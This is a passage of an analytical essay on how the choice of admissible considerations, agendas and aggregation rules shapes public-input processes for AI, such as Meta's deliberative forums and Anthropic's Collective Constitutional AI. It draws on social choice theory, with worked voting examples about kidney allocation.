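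The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, rose from 39.5 to 60.0 percent. But the briefing contained the answers to all the knowledge questions, so careful reading could explain the improvement without any discussion.

The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent between the two questionnaires. Using a chatbot might well change a person's mind about whether it should sound human, regardless of the briefing.

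Some evidence suggests that the briefing did not simply push everyone towards one answer. Spaniards became keener on humanlike chatbots, while the share of Germans who opposed them rose from 37.0 to 45.4 percent. Brazilian men and women disagreed more about them after deliberating than before. Each country held its own discussions, which may have gone in different directions, but the translations and the experts' answers may also have differed between countries.

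### What participants can add, and what they cannot change

Participants in the forum on glasses brought up many practical points. Some thought the glasses should switch themselves on in an emergency, or describe the surroundings to a person with poor sight. Others worried that students would cheat, or that wearers would stop thinking for themselves. Any of these points might have come from the briefing, so they do not show whether people think of considerations that a briefing has missed. Researchers could find out by comparing the discussion transcripts with the printed arguments.

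The 2023 forum offers slightly better evidence that people raise points outside the agenda. Participants mentioned the risk that AI would displace workers, although none of the twelve sets of proposals was about jobs. Each group of participants also writes its own questions for the experts, so it can raise a neglected point with the panel.

In a deliberative poll, participants can raise almost any consideration and let it influence their ratings. But only the considerations behind the organisers' proposals can become a recommendation, because the final questionnaire contains nothing else. A participant could rate always-on recording from 0 to 10, but had no way to say they supported it for blind people and opposed it for everyone else. Someone who cared about jobs could rate a proposal lower for that reason, but nobody reading the results would know why.

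The organisers first choose the question. Meta selects topics that it considers significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. In 2023 it also chose the countries, all with many Meta users. The question was what principles should guide AI's "engagement with users", which directed attention to people who use chatbots and away from those whose work or data the companies rely on.

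The wording of a proposal can also include an argument. All three proposals about past conversations said that chatbots would use them "to offer the best user experience". None mentioned that the data could leak or that the company had a commercial interest in keeping it. The briefing did print arguments against each proposal, but participants had to remember those when they answered, while the benefit was in the text in front of them.

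Participants may have trouble looking beyond the printed arguments. For the forum on glasses, the lab offered a chatbot, which 56.5 percent of the American participants used. It drew only on the briefing and refused unrelated questions. These limits reduced the risk that the chatbot would mislead people, but they also meant it could not help anyone who suspected that the briefing had left something out.

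The panels give a missing point a better chance of coming up, provided the experts know about it and take it seriously. At both Meta forums on chatbots and glasses, many of the experts came from the advisory committee that vetted the briefing. Drawing on the committee is convenient because its members already know the subject, but if they overlooked a consideration when they read the briefing, they may overlook it again when answering questions.

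Finally, a list of options can omit the people participants worry about. Americans objected that constant recording "disrespect[s] other people that may not want to be captured". The lab then asked who should decide how people may use AI glasses in public: people themselves, guided by social norms; companies; governments; the AI assistant; or nobody. A participant who thought bystanders should have to agree had no option for that view.

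### When members write the recommendations

A citizens' assembly avoids part of this problem. Its members, also chosen at random, hear from experts and discuss the subject, but they usually draft their own recommendations before voting on them. A member could propose that glasses be allowed to record continuously only for people with poor sight, and try to persuade the others.

Snohomish County in Washington State recently asked 40 randomly selected residents how its local government should use AI. They met over three weekends and considered issues such as bias, accuracy, the environmental impact of data centres and ways to make county services more efficient. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that the residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Together they worked over 1,000 hours.

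That time is one drawback of letting people write their own conclusions, and the small size of the group is another. If 40 randomly chosen people vote on a recommendation, the result could easily differ by 15 percentage points from how the whole population would vote after the same process. With the 393 Americans in the 2023 forum, that margin would be about five points, ignoring the problems with the sample. A different 40 residents might also have written different recommendations. Nobody can measure how opinion changed on a recommendation that did not exist when the process began, which makes it harder to tell what the deliberation achieved.

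The county still chose the question, and someone had to invite the experts. A resident who thought the county should spend its money on roads instead of AI was in the same position as the kidney respondent who objects to comparing patients' lives. But the resident could have asked the assembly to recommend using no AI.

An organiser could combine the two methods by having a small assembly write the proposals and then using a deliberative poll to test them on a larger sample. People outside the assembly would then help judge the considerations it raised, and the sponsor would not have written the proposals.

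### Whether a sponsor can ask a fair question

The most obvious objection to these forums is that the company paying for them can choose the questions that suit it. The problem is not limited to Meta, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also commissioned deliberative projects, according to a comparison by Malkin and Alnemr.

In the 2024 forum, for example, Meta and the lab asked participants how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in those countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", and describes a future in which AI is more tailored to each person. It also reports that participants wanted transparency and control. But Meta and the lab assumed in their question that agents would be personalised, so the answers are weak evidence that people wanted them to be.

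The 2023 results could have supported a different headline. In all four countries, a majority favoured chatbots that give standardised responses without relying on users' data. A majority also favoured chatbots that use people's online activity, with permission, to personalise responses. Participants could support both because they rated each proposal separately. A privacy campaigner and a company that wants to personalise its chatbot can therefore each cite a majority.

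A sceptic might also notice that people tend to leave these forums with a better opinion of AI. In all ten national samples for which the lab gives figures between 2023 and 2025, the share who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose afterwards, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points. Perhaps people who learn about AI find that they had feared it too much. But to rule out the sponsor's influence, the lab would have to give some participants a briefing written from scratch by an independent group.

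The organisers reply that they have built in safeguards against bias. Meta says it works with academics, civil society organisations and experts in deliberation partly for this reason. Stanford publishes the results, including ones Meta is unlikely to have welcomed. For example, 72.7 percent of Americans opposed constant recording by AI glasses, which Meta hopes to sell. The lab has also begun reporting back to past participants, and Meta is supporting independent researchers who will examine the data.

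These are good reasons to trust the figures, and they make it unlikely that participants read crude propaganda. They answer the complaint about the agenda less well, because correcting a misleading argument about AI glasses does not help a participant who wanted the forum to discuss something else. Chang and colleagues say that participants kept some opinions "even after they were subjected to all the counter arguments", but this would be true only if the organisers had thought of every counterargument.

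In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could ask whether companies should build a system at all, which a company has little reason to put to a vote. Someone would still have to write its first briefing and choose its experts, and that person's omissions would be as hard to see as a sponsor's.

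A company could make a smaller change, while keeping its sponsorship, by letting participants add proposals to the final questionnaire after the discussions. Members of the public could add proposals in the online vote on chatbot rules that Anthropic helped to run. The lab would have no earlier answers to compare, but it could also put the new proposals to the control group. A proposal that bystanders must consent to being filmed might then get its own rating.

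## How the choice of considerations can change the collective result

Some limits on considerations, such as leaving shirt colour out of the kidney survey, make no difference to the result, but others can reverse it even though nobody has changed their mind.

### What it means to respect a limit

Think of a case as a list of features. For a choice between two kidney patients, the list contains each patient's age, dependents, criminal record and so on. A rule gives a decision for every possible case. If *S* is the admissible set, the rule respects *S* when it treats alike any two cases that agree on every feature in *S*:

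if *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ for every feature *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*)

Here *x* and *y* are cases, and *f*(*x*) is the decision in case *x*. If *S* contains age and dependents but not criminal record, a network that gives the kidney to the younger of two childless patients must still do so even if the younger one is a burglar.

The economist Amartya Sen has for decades analysed moral and political principles by the information they use. In *Information and invariance in normative choice*, Sen (1986) argues that we can understand any principle of choice by asking what information it uses and what it rules out. He traces the idea back to Kant and the demand for similar judgments in similar circumstances. We can't apply that demand until we decide which circumstances count as similar. A principle usually implies these limits without stating them. In a chapter of the *Handbook of Social Choice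 and Welfare*, Sen (2011) gives the example of majority voting, which uses people's votes but ignores their wealth, their social standing and how strongly they feel.

Hiding the excluded features from respondents and removing the features' influence afterwards can both produce a rule that respects *S*, but the two rules may differ. Respondents who cannot see a feature may guess at it. Removing its influence later avoids the guessing, but is only straightforward if each feature has a separate weight. Suppose a respondent counts dependents in a patient's favour only when the patient has no criminal record. To remove the record's influence, a researcher has to treat both patients in a comparison as having the same record. Dependents then count if that record is clean, but not if it contains convictions. Either choice respects *S*, so the researcher needs some other reason to pick one.

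### How removing one factor reverses a vote

Change some facts about the two patients from the kidney survey. Patient A is still 34 and once served a sentence for burglary, but has no children. Patient B is still 61 with no record, but is now raising two grandchildren. Age favours A, while dependents and criminal record favour B. The public falls into three groups, which give these factors different weights:

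| Share of the public | Age (favours A) | Dependents (favours B) | Criminal record (favours B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 35% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Everyone adds up the points for each patient and votes for the one with more. The result depends on which factors the network admits:

| Admitted factors | 40% group | 35% group | 25% group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | A, 3 to 2 | B, 3 to 2 | B, 3 to 1 | B wins 60 to 40 |
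| Age and dependents | A, 3 to 1 | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | A wins 75 to 25 |
| Dependents and record | B, 2 to 0 | B, 3 to 0 | B, 3 to 0 | B wins unanimously |
| Age and record | A, 3 to 1 | Tied, 2 to 2 | Tied, 1 to 1 | 40 for A, 60 undecided |
| Age only | A, 3 to 0 | A, 2 to 0 | A, 1 to 0 | A wins unanimously |

The 35 percent group causes the reversal when the network drops the criminal record. These people prefer B by one point, but the record gave B two, so without it they switch to the other patient. Dropping a factor changes a person's vote when it gave their preferred patient more points than that patient's lead. The 25 percent group prefers B by two points and got only one of them from the record, so it stays with B. An organiser therefore has most reason to worry about close decisions and about factors that many people weigh heavily.

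The result also reverses if the network averages the points across the whole public instead of counting votes. B leads by 2.60 to 2.15 when all three factors count, and A leads by 2.15 to 1.25 when the record is left out. Forcing people to choose can distort the result further. When people may weigh only age and the record, 60 percent are undecided. If they picked at random, the network would report about 70 percent for A, although only 40 percent preferred A.

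The network may still have been right to exclude the record. If an old burglary should not affect who gets a kidney, the vote for B was a mistake and the limit corrected it. But the network can't simply announce that the public chose A, because the public did so under the network's condition that criminal records did not count.

### Voting on the factors

The network could try to avoid setting the condition itself by asking people to vote on the factors first, as in the two-stage kidney survey. That can produce a list that nobody wants. Take three voters, each of whom accepts a different two of the three factors:

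| | Should age count? | Should dependents count? | Should criminal record count? | Should all three count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every factor passes by two votes to one, so the network counts all three, which every voter opposes.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same pattern in a workplace. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three accept each condition, but each employee rejects a different one, so nobody wants the guard. The group buys the guard if it decides by voting on the conditions, but rejects it if it votes directly on the purchase, even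 though a majority accepts each condition for buying it. Legal scholars had already noticed this problem in courts with several judges.

List and Pettit proved that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. They looked for a method of combining judgments that would

- work for any set of consistent individual views;
- treat all voters alike; and
- treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with exactly the same supporters get the same verdict.

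They also required the group, like each voter, to reach a verdict on every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows logically from its verdicts. No method can always meet all the requirements when the questions include two independent propositions and their combination, such as "age should count", "dependents should count" and "both should count".

The network therefore has to give something up, such as people's views of the list as a whole. The two-stage survey ignores those views and lets the votes on single factors decide the list. List and Pettit call this a priority strategy and point out that people may disagree about which questions should have priority. For example, a voter might care more about keeping the list short than about any factor on it. The network could instead give somebody authority to resolve contradictions, but that would return the decision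 to an expert or the sponsor.

The network could instead require a larger majority. With *k* questions, a group that accepts only views supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members will never accept contradictory ones. The network's ballot has four questions, so a view needs more than three-quarters support, and no single factor gets that much. Only the unanimous view that the three factors should not all count passes, which leaves the network without a decision on which to drop.

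Broad agreement on each factor makes the problem much smaller. If a share *s* of the public accepts each of *n* factors, at least 1 − *n*(1 − *s*) must accept all of them. With three factors accepted by 90 percent each, at least 70 percent accept the whole list, but with three accepted by two-thirds each, there may be nobody who does. An approved list also does the most harm when people have to use everything on it, and the voters in the example would lose little if the second stage let each of them ignore the factor they had rejected.

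### Cycles, agendas and Arrow's theorem

List and Pettit's result belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences or judgments. The Marquis de Condorcet described one of the field's oldest puzzles in 1785. Suppose three patients, X, Y and Z, need the same kidney, and three voters must choose who gets it. The first voter favors younger patients and ranks them X, Y, Z. The second favors patients with more dependents and ranks them Y, Z, X. The third favors patients who have waited longer and ranks them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z by the same margin, and Z beats X, so whichever patient gets the kidney, a majority would rather give it to another.

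Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that replacing majority voting does not remove this kind of difficulty. He considered methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required a method to work for any combination of individual rankings and never produce a cycle. He also required that the group prefer X to Y if everyone does, and that its ranking of X and Y depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only method that meets all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

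The usual way out, according to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, is to let people's views about Z affect the group's ranking of X and Y. That makes many methods possible, but they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
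|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Under the Borda rule, Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Under instant-runoff voting, Z is eliminated because it has the fewest first choices, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. The ranked pairs method uses the head-to-head contests, which form the same cycle as before. It discards the narrowest result, X's 12 to 11 win over Y, so Y comes first.

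Another response, listed in *Social choice* (Sen, 2008), is to restrict the preferences that the method has to handle. The best-known restriction is to single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. For example, if the network asked whether age should count for nothing, a little or a lot, few people would prefer both extremes to the middle. When an odd number of people all have single-peaked preferences, majority voting can't cycle, and the favourite of the person in the middle wins.

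An organiser can also avoid a cycle by admitting only one consideration. If only age counts, all three voters rank X first. If only dependents count, they all rank Y first, and if only waiting time counts, they all rank Z first. The kidney therefore goes to a different patient under each limit. Arrow's theorem helps to explain why an organiser might want some restriction, but it gives no reason to choose one of these over another.

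When there is a cycle, the order of the votes can also decide the winner. If the voters compare X with Y and then the winner with Z, they end up with Z. If they start with Y and Z, they end up with X. The patient who enters last wins, so a chair who knows this can choose the winner by setting the order.

Charles Plott and Michael Levine became interested in agendas partly because they belonged to a flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. The members had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but disagreed strongly about those, and would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they reported research suggesting that someone can sometimes control a group's decision by controlling the agenda alone. They did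 not yet know how far this power extends or exactly what it depends on.

The political scientist William Riker thought such power was a normal part of politics, and he coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of arranging other people's choices to one's own advantage. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker points out that a committee of eleven has over a thousand possible winning majorities. If its members can judge the matter by several standards, almost any proposal that one majority adopts will lose to another that a different majority prefers. People's preferences therefore do not determine the outcome, and Riker argued in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980) that political scientists also have to study institutions.

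Riker attributed the American Civil War to politicians' arbitrary manipulation of the issues. The political theorist Gerry Mackie disputes this in *Democracy Defended*. Mackie examined every serious historical example of cycling and instability, found that nearly all the factual claims were mistaken, and concluded that cycles and agenda control are not common or harmful enough to cast doubt on democracy.

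Even if Mackie is right, survey organisers have less reason to feel reassured. Legislators who lose because an opponent changed the subject can usually change it back, but someone filling in a questionnaire cannot. Dropping the criminal record was also enough to reverse the result between patients A and B without a cycle. There were only two patients, everybody had consistent preferences, and the network counted the votes fairly.

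### What this means for AI built on public values

Some researchers have suggested designing AI to follow society's combined ethical views, partly so that its designers don't have to impose their own. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, replies that society has no single combined view for an AI to follow. The designers first have to decide whose views to include, how to find out what those people think and how to combine the answers. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it would need an initial procedure to make them. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and other countries depended on a vote by men.

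The choice of considerations mainly affects how researchers find out what people think. Baum cites 41 studies whose estimates of the rate at which people discount future gains and losses range from −6 percent to infinity. A negative rate means that people care more about the future than the present, and an infinite rate means that they do not care about the future at all. Some studies covered money and others health, but Baum attributes much of the variation to the methods. Likewise, a self-driving car might learn to drive fast by observing an environmentalist who speeds, or to save fuel by asking the same person how people ought to drive.

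Baum concludes that designers who follow public opinion still have to make ethical decisions, and that this strengthens the case for choosing an AI's values directly. That conclusion may be too quick, because designers can vary the method and see which results stay the same. For example, several studies of self-driving cars that used different methods found that people rejected gender as a consideration. Baum's objection is stronger where the result changes with the method.

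People could also exploit these choices to change the result. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) accepts that some manipulation might be good and wants to use ethics to distinguish good manipulation from bad. A hospital network that excluded race to keep prejudice out of its algorithm would presumably defend the exclusion on ethical grounds.

Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful about using social choice. They focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. If the raters disagree, this process combines their preferences in a way that nobody has explicitly chosen. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a method openly, with its advantages and drawbacks in mind.

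One suggestion from Conitzer and colleagues is to have raters justify their rankings using principles from a fixed menu. The developers would train the system to judge answers by each principle separately and then combine those judgments. This would make people's reasons much easier to see. But a rater who disliked an answer for a reason missing from the menu would have to omit that reason or attribute it to another principle, which would teach the system something false about that principle. Conitzer and colleagues also worry that someone could abuse corrections for psychological biases "to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback".

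An organiser can also distort a result by adding options. In another example, 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Somebody then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between them, so the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent. Near-duplicates like these are common among chatbot answers, and the Borda rule, which some standard training methods implicitly use, handles them badly.

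Near-duplicate considerations can cause a similar problem. In the choice between A and B, the network might list "age" and "years of life ahead" as separate factors. If respondents gave each the full weight they had given to age, the 35 percent group would favour A by 4 to 3. A would then win 75 to 25, reversing the vote even though the network had not removed any considerations.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, separates moral aggregation, which combines values, from social aggregation, which combines people's views. (Seth Baum, who wrote the papers above, is a different researcher.) The kidney survey involves both, because each respondent weighs youth against grandchildren before the network counts the respondents. A better voting method would improve only the count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of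 recent research, shows how social choice can expose failures in how developers combine feedback, but they combine it after somebody has already decided what the people giving it could see.

### Whether discussion removes the problem

Political theorists who favour deliberation have an answer to Arrow and Riker. Miller (1992) argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. People may still disagree afterwards, but they are more likely to agree on what they disagree about. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, built on this with a more general argument that the impossibility theorems identify the conditions under which groups can make meaningful decisions, and that deliberation can help bring those conditions about.

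Discussion could also help the three voters who ended up with the unwanted list. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that an odd number of people can safely vote on each proposition if they can line up so that, on every question, the supporters all stand to one side of the opponents. The three voters cannot line up like this, because whoever stands in the middle rejects a factor that both neighbours accept. But suppose they talk and find that they differ mainly in how many personal facts they think a hospital should use. One now accepts only age, another accepts age and dependents, and the third accepts age, dependents and criminal record. Age passes unanimously, dependents pass by two to one, and criminal record fails by two to one. The network gets a list that the middle voter fully supports.

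In *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2004), the economist Jonathan Aldred thought Dryzek and List had shown that much of the supposed conflict between the two fields was illusory, but he criticised details of their argument. Dryzek and List (2004) replied by clarifying how they had used two of Arrow's conditions, and admitted some ambiguity about one. List and Pettit left open whether deliberation brings people closer together.

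Participants may line up along a dimension that the organisers supplied. A briefing that presents kidney allocation as a choice between youth and fairness could lead everyone to place their views somewhere between those two, and majority voting would work smoothly. Another briefing might produce an equally smooth vote with a different winner. An orderly result shows that participants shared a way of looking at the problem, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

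### Guessing what is missing

Respondents can still think about a factor that a survey hides. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) gives an example from elections. If a survey shows a candidate's race but not the candidate's party, respondents may guess the party from the race. Race could then affect their choices only through their beliefs about the party. People may likewise infer a candidate's ideology from gender, or a foreign country's racial makeup from whether it is a democracy.

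Researchers can't easily predict these guesses. Marketing researchers have the same difficulty when they use conjoint experiments to study what consumers want and a product description leaves something out. If a camera's description omits its storage capacity, someone comparing it with another camera might ignore the omission, assume the capacity is average or take the omission as a bad sign. Alba and Cooke (2004), in *When Absence Begets Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, report that academic research had found no consistent answer to how people respond to missing information, and that practitioners tended to treat the issue as a nuisance.

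In the kidney survey, respondents' guesses could cancel the effect of the pre-filter. When the network hid criminal records, A won 75 to 25. Suppose respondents assume that A, a childless 34-year-old, is 60 percentage points more likely to have a record than B, a 61-year-old who is raising grandchildren, and so give that guess 60 percent of the weight they would give a known record. For the 35 percent group, this adds 1.2 points to B's total, so B leads by 2.2 to 2. The other groups vote as before, and B wins 60 to 40, just as if the survey had mentioned the record. Reversing this vote takes a strong assumption, since a gap below 50 percentage points would leave A ahead, but a weaker assumption would be enough in a closer contest.

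Guessing also changes what the survey appears to show about age. A researcher who saw only ages and dependents might conclude that the 35 percent group gives youth a weight of 0.8, when its real weight is 2 and suspicion of young people has subtracted 1.2. Although the network would have hidden criminal records to protect former offenders, an algorithm that used the lower figure would put every young patient at a disadvantage, including those who had never committed a crime.

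Researchers can avoid this by showing the record and removing its influence later, because they can then compare younger and older patients with the same record. If the network doesn't want anyone to choose by criminal record, it can tell respondents that neither patient has one, so they have nothing to guess. This takes one sentence per factor, but a survey that did it for every fact people might infer would be too long to read carefully. If the survey leaves out many of these facts, researchers may mistake the influence of one factor for that of another.

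### Excluded factors that return through proxies

Proxies such as postcodes work without any guessing, and a simple calculation shows how large their effect can be. Suppose the network's algorithm ignores race but gives 10 points to patients from a certain postcode, because they live far from the nearest dialysis centre. In one racial group, 80 percent of patients live there, and in another, 20 percent do. The average gap between the groups is:

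10 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 6 points

The algorithm still satisfies an admissible set that excludes race. It gives the same score to any two patients who share a postcode and every other admitted feature, whatever their race. The formal definition compares individual cases and does not limit the difference between group averages.

Several weak proxies can have as much effect as a strong one. Suppose the network adds three more factors worth 10 points each, and each applies to 60 percent of the favoured group and 40 percent of the other. Each factor then adds 2 points to the gap, doubling it to 12. People who reviewed these factors one at a time would probably not object to any of them.

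One group may live further from treatment, so a gap does not prove that the algorithm is unfair. Whether the postcode should stay depends on why people wanted it to count. If they cared about the journey, the network could record each patient's travel time instead. Patients in the postcode who live near a dialysis centre would then lose their 10 points, and patients elsewhere with long journeys would gain some. Any remaining gap would reflect a difference that respondents had asked the network to consider.

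## What was removed when the public was asked to write rules for AI models

In July 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. A grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle in the model's constitution, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". The chatbot then learns from those picks. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution then in use, and Collective Constitutional AI tested whether the public could supply another.

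Their suggestions went through several limits on the way to a model:

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 US adults who had recently read and talked about generative AI |
| Submission | 1,127 statements, by the organisers' count |
| Moderation | 275 statements |
| Cut by level of agreement | Statements containing 95 distinct ideas |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles |

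Huang and colleagues described these steps and released the votes on individual statements, so outsiders can check some of the organisers' judgments against those votes.

### Who could take part

A survey company recruited people to match the US adult population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which it did not track. To qualify, people had to say they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read a news article about it in the past four months.

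Huang and colleagues describe these questions as a way to exclude people with no familiarity with AI. They expected this to introduce little bias, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by that March. But passing required much more than having heard of ChatGPT. Someone who used it every day at work but never mentioned it at home would have failed. The organisers had a practical reason for the questions, since people in pilots without them posted spam or went off topic, and attempts to explain the subject had not helped. Still, people who know little about AI may have different worries about it from people who follow the news, and those worries had less chance of reaching the list.

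Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding one.

### What the moderators deleted

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set in advance. It deleted statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, as well as statements about a product's capabilities rather than its values. Where possible, it rewrote statements instead, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." The account that posted the seed statements also posted at least nine later ones, which are probably such rewrites. One of them, "The AI shouldn't be censored at all",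 received 980 votes, with 483 against and 391 in favor.

The organisers report that moderation removed 852 of 1,127 statements, or 76 percent. That total may be too high. They also report 38,252 votes and an average of 34 per person, which implies about 1,125 voters rather than the 1,002 they list, so 1,127 may be a count of people mistakenly recorded as a count of statements. The released file numbers statements in order of submission, and the last one kept is number 915. A total near 915 would mean that moderation removed about 640 statements, or 70 percent.

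Most of the removed statements were probably duplicates or nonsense. Duplicates should become more common as the list grows, because there are more earlier statements to repeat. About 37 percent of the first 216 statements after the seeds survived, compared with about 26 percent of the later ones. On the first evening, while only about five new people joined, 24 consecutive submissions were all removed, which looks like one or two people flooding the site. This evidence is indirect, because the organisers did not publish a breakdown by reason. They did release data from before and after processing, so someone else should be able to produce one.

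A few of the deletions they quote were neither duplicates nor nonsense:

| Deleted statement | Organisers' explanation | What people could no longer vote on |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI should report illegal activity" | The model cannot report anything | Whether a chatbot should inform on its users |
| "The AI should be up to date with all current events" | This takes more than a new constitution | Very little, since it asks for a better product |
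| "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record", with a call to limit illegal uses | A judgment call, with no criterion named | Whether a person's past should cost them access to AI |

A chatbot that only writes text cannot call the police, so the explanation for the first deletion was accurate in 2023. But the participant had also raised the moral question of whether an AI should side with the law against its user. The moderators could have kept some of that question by rewriting the statement as "The AI should urge users to report crimes." Companies now build agents that act outside the chat window, so an organiser who deleted the statement today would need a different argument.

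The statement about criminal records proposed both limiting illegal uses of AI and keeping people with records away from it. Other participants also wanted to limit illegal uses, and the constitution tells the model not to encourage unlawful acts. The proposal to keep people with records away from AI was dropped entirely. There was a good technical case against it, because a constitution governs what a model writes, not who may open an account. The moderators may also have thought it unfair to former offenders. Huang and colleagues list the deletion among their "subjective judgment calls" and add that reasonable people can disagree, but they don't say which objection led to it.

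The organisers could have let people vote on the proposal to exclude people with criminal records. A statement opposing diversity, equity and inclusion in AI training reached the ballot and failed for lack of support, so the organisers could report that the public had rejected it. Sparing participants with criminal records from reading the proposal would be a good reason to delete it if it were abusive, but is a weaker reason to delete a politely worded policy that most voters would probably have rejected.

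### Group-aware consensus and the 95 ideas

After the vote, the organisers ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus. This score multiplies a statement's rate of agreement in each opinion group:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

Here *s* is a statement, and each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group would vote "agree". Polis forms the groups from the votes by placing people who vote alike close together on a map and dividing the map into clusters. In this case there were two groups.

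The organisers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the effective cut-off at 0.723. If 85 percent of each group agreed with a statement, it scored 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and just missed. With three groups, the same support would score only 0.614, and each group would need about 90 percent agreement to reach 0.723. (The organisers were counting ideas, so with three groups their cut-off would have fallen along with the scores. The extra group would have changed which statements came top more than how many got in.)

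Multiplying the groups' agreement rates gives a small group a veto. If 100 of 1,000 voters form one group and 28 of them do not agree, that group's rate is 72 percent and the score cannot exceed 0.72, even if the other 900 voters all agree. The organisers chose this measure partly to protect against the "tyranny of the majority".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on the law and AI training, describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern.

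A majority was far from enough for a statement to be kept. "The AI should act in support of democracy" received 159 votes in favor and 47 against, with 34 passes, and scored 0.44. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, so a statement could fail because many people were unsure about it.

The group-by-group calculation did little to protect a minority in this vote, because the two groups mostly thought alike. Their rates of agreement on the 21 seed statements never differed by more than ten percentage points. Huang and colleagues give two examples of "conflicting public statements" that they say failed for lack of consensus across the groups. One put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. But between 56 and 62 percent of each group agreed with each statement, so both groups were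 divided internally in much the same way. The organisers had written both statements as seeds.

The number 95 came from Anthropic's constitution, which contained that many distinct ideas. The organisers had not adapted their training method and thought it more likely to work on a document of similar length and density. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point, and that they could have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training. Because they matched the company's document instead, its length decided how much of the public's list got in. The median statement scored 0.70, so the cut fell in a crowded part of the ranking. These were some of the statements on either side of it:

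| Statement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI should be kind | 0.730 | Included |
| The AI should state that it does not have definite answers to everything | 0.725 | Included |
| The AI should know and respect all religions | 0.722 | Excluded |
| AI should be a net positive for society | 0.721 | Excluded |
| AI should be controlled and have limits | 0.718 | Excluded |

About 100 to 200 people voted on each of these, so a few different votes could have changed the order. A slightly longer company constitution would have let in all five.

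### Whether the seed statements mattered

Seven of the 21 seed statements drew on Anthropic's constitution. The organisers wrote the others to cover a range of views, including some they expected to be controversial. They thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants added so many statements and only the first few voters would have been more likely to see the seeds.

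The votes don't support that second reason. The seed about the common good received 953 votes, the one about historical injustices 939, and the one about marginalised communities 926, so nearly everyone saw them. All the seeds together received about 8,100 votes, or about eight per participant. That was roughly a fifth of all votes, although the seeds made up less than a tenth of the ballot. People had to vote before they could write, so most had probably read several seeds by the time they proposed a rule.

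Nine of the 21 seeds scored above the cutoff, and each can be traced to one of the 75 principles. The organisers merged five of them with similar statements from participants. The other four, about threats, torture, human rights and unreliable information, entered the constitution although they were not based on any participant's statement. Five of the seven seeds based on Anthropic's principles passed, but none of the eight that the organisers had marked as potentially controversial did.

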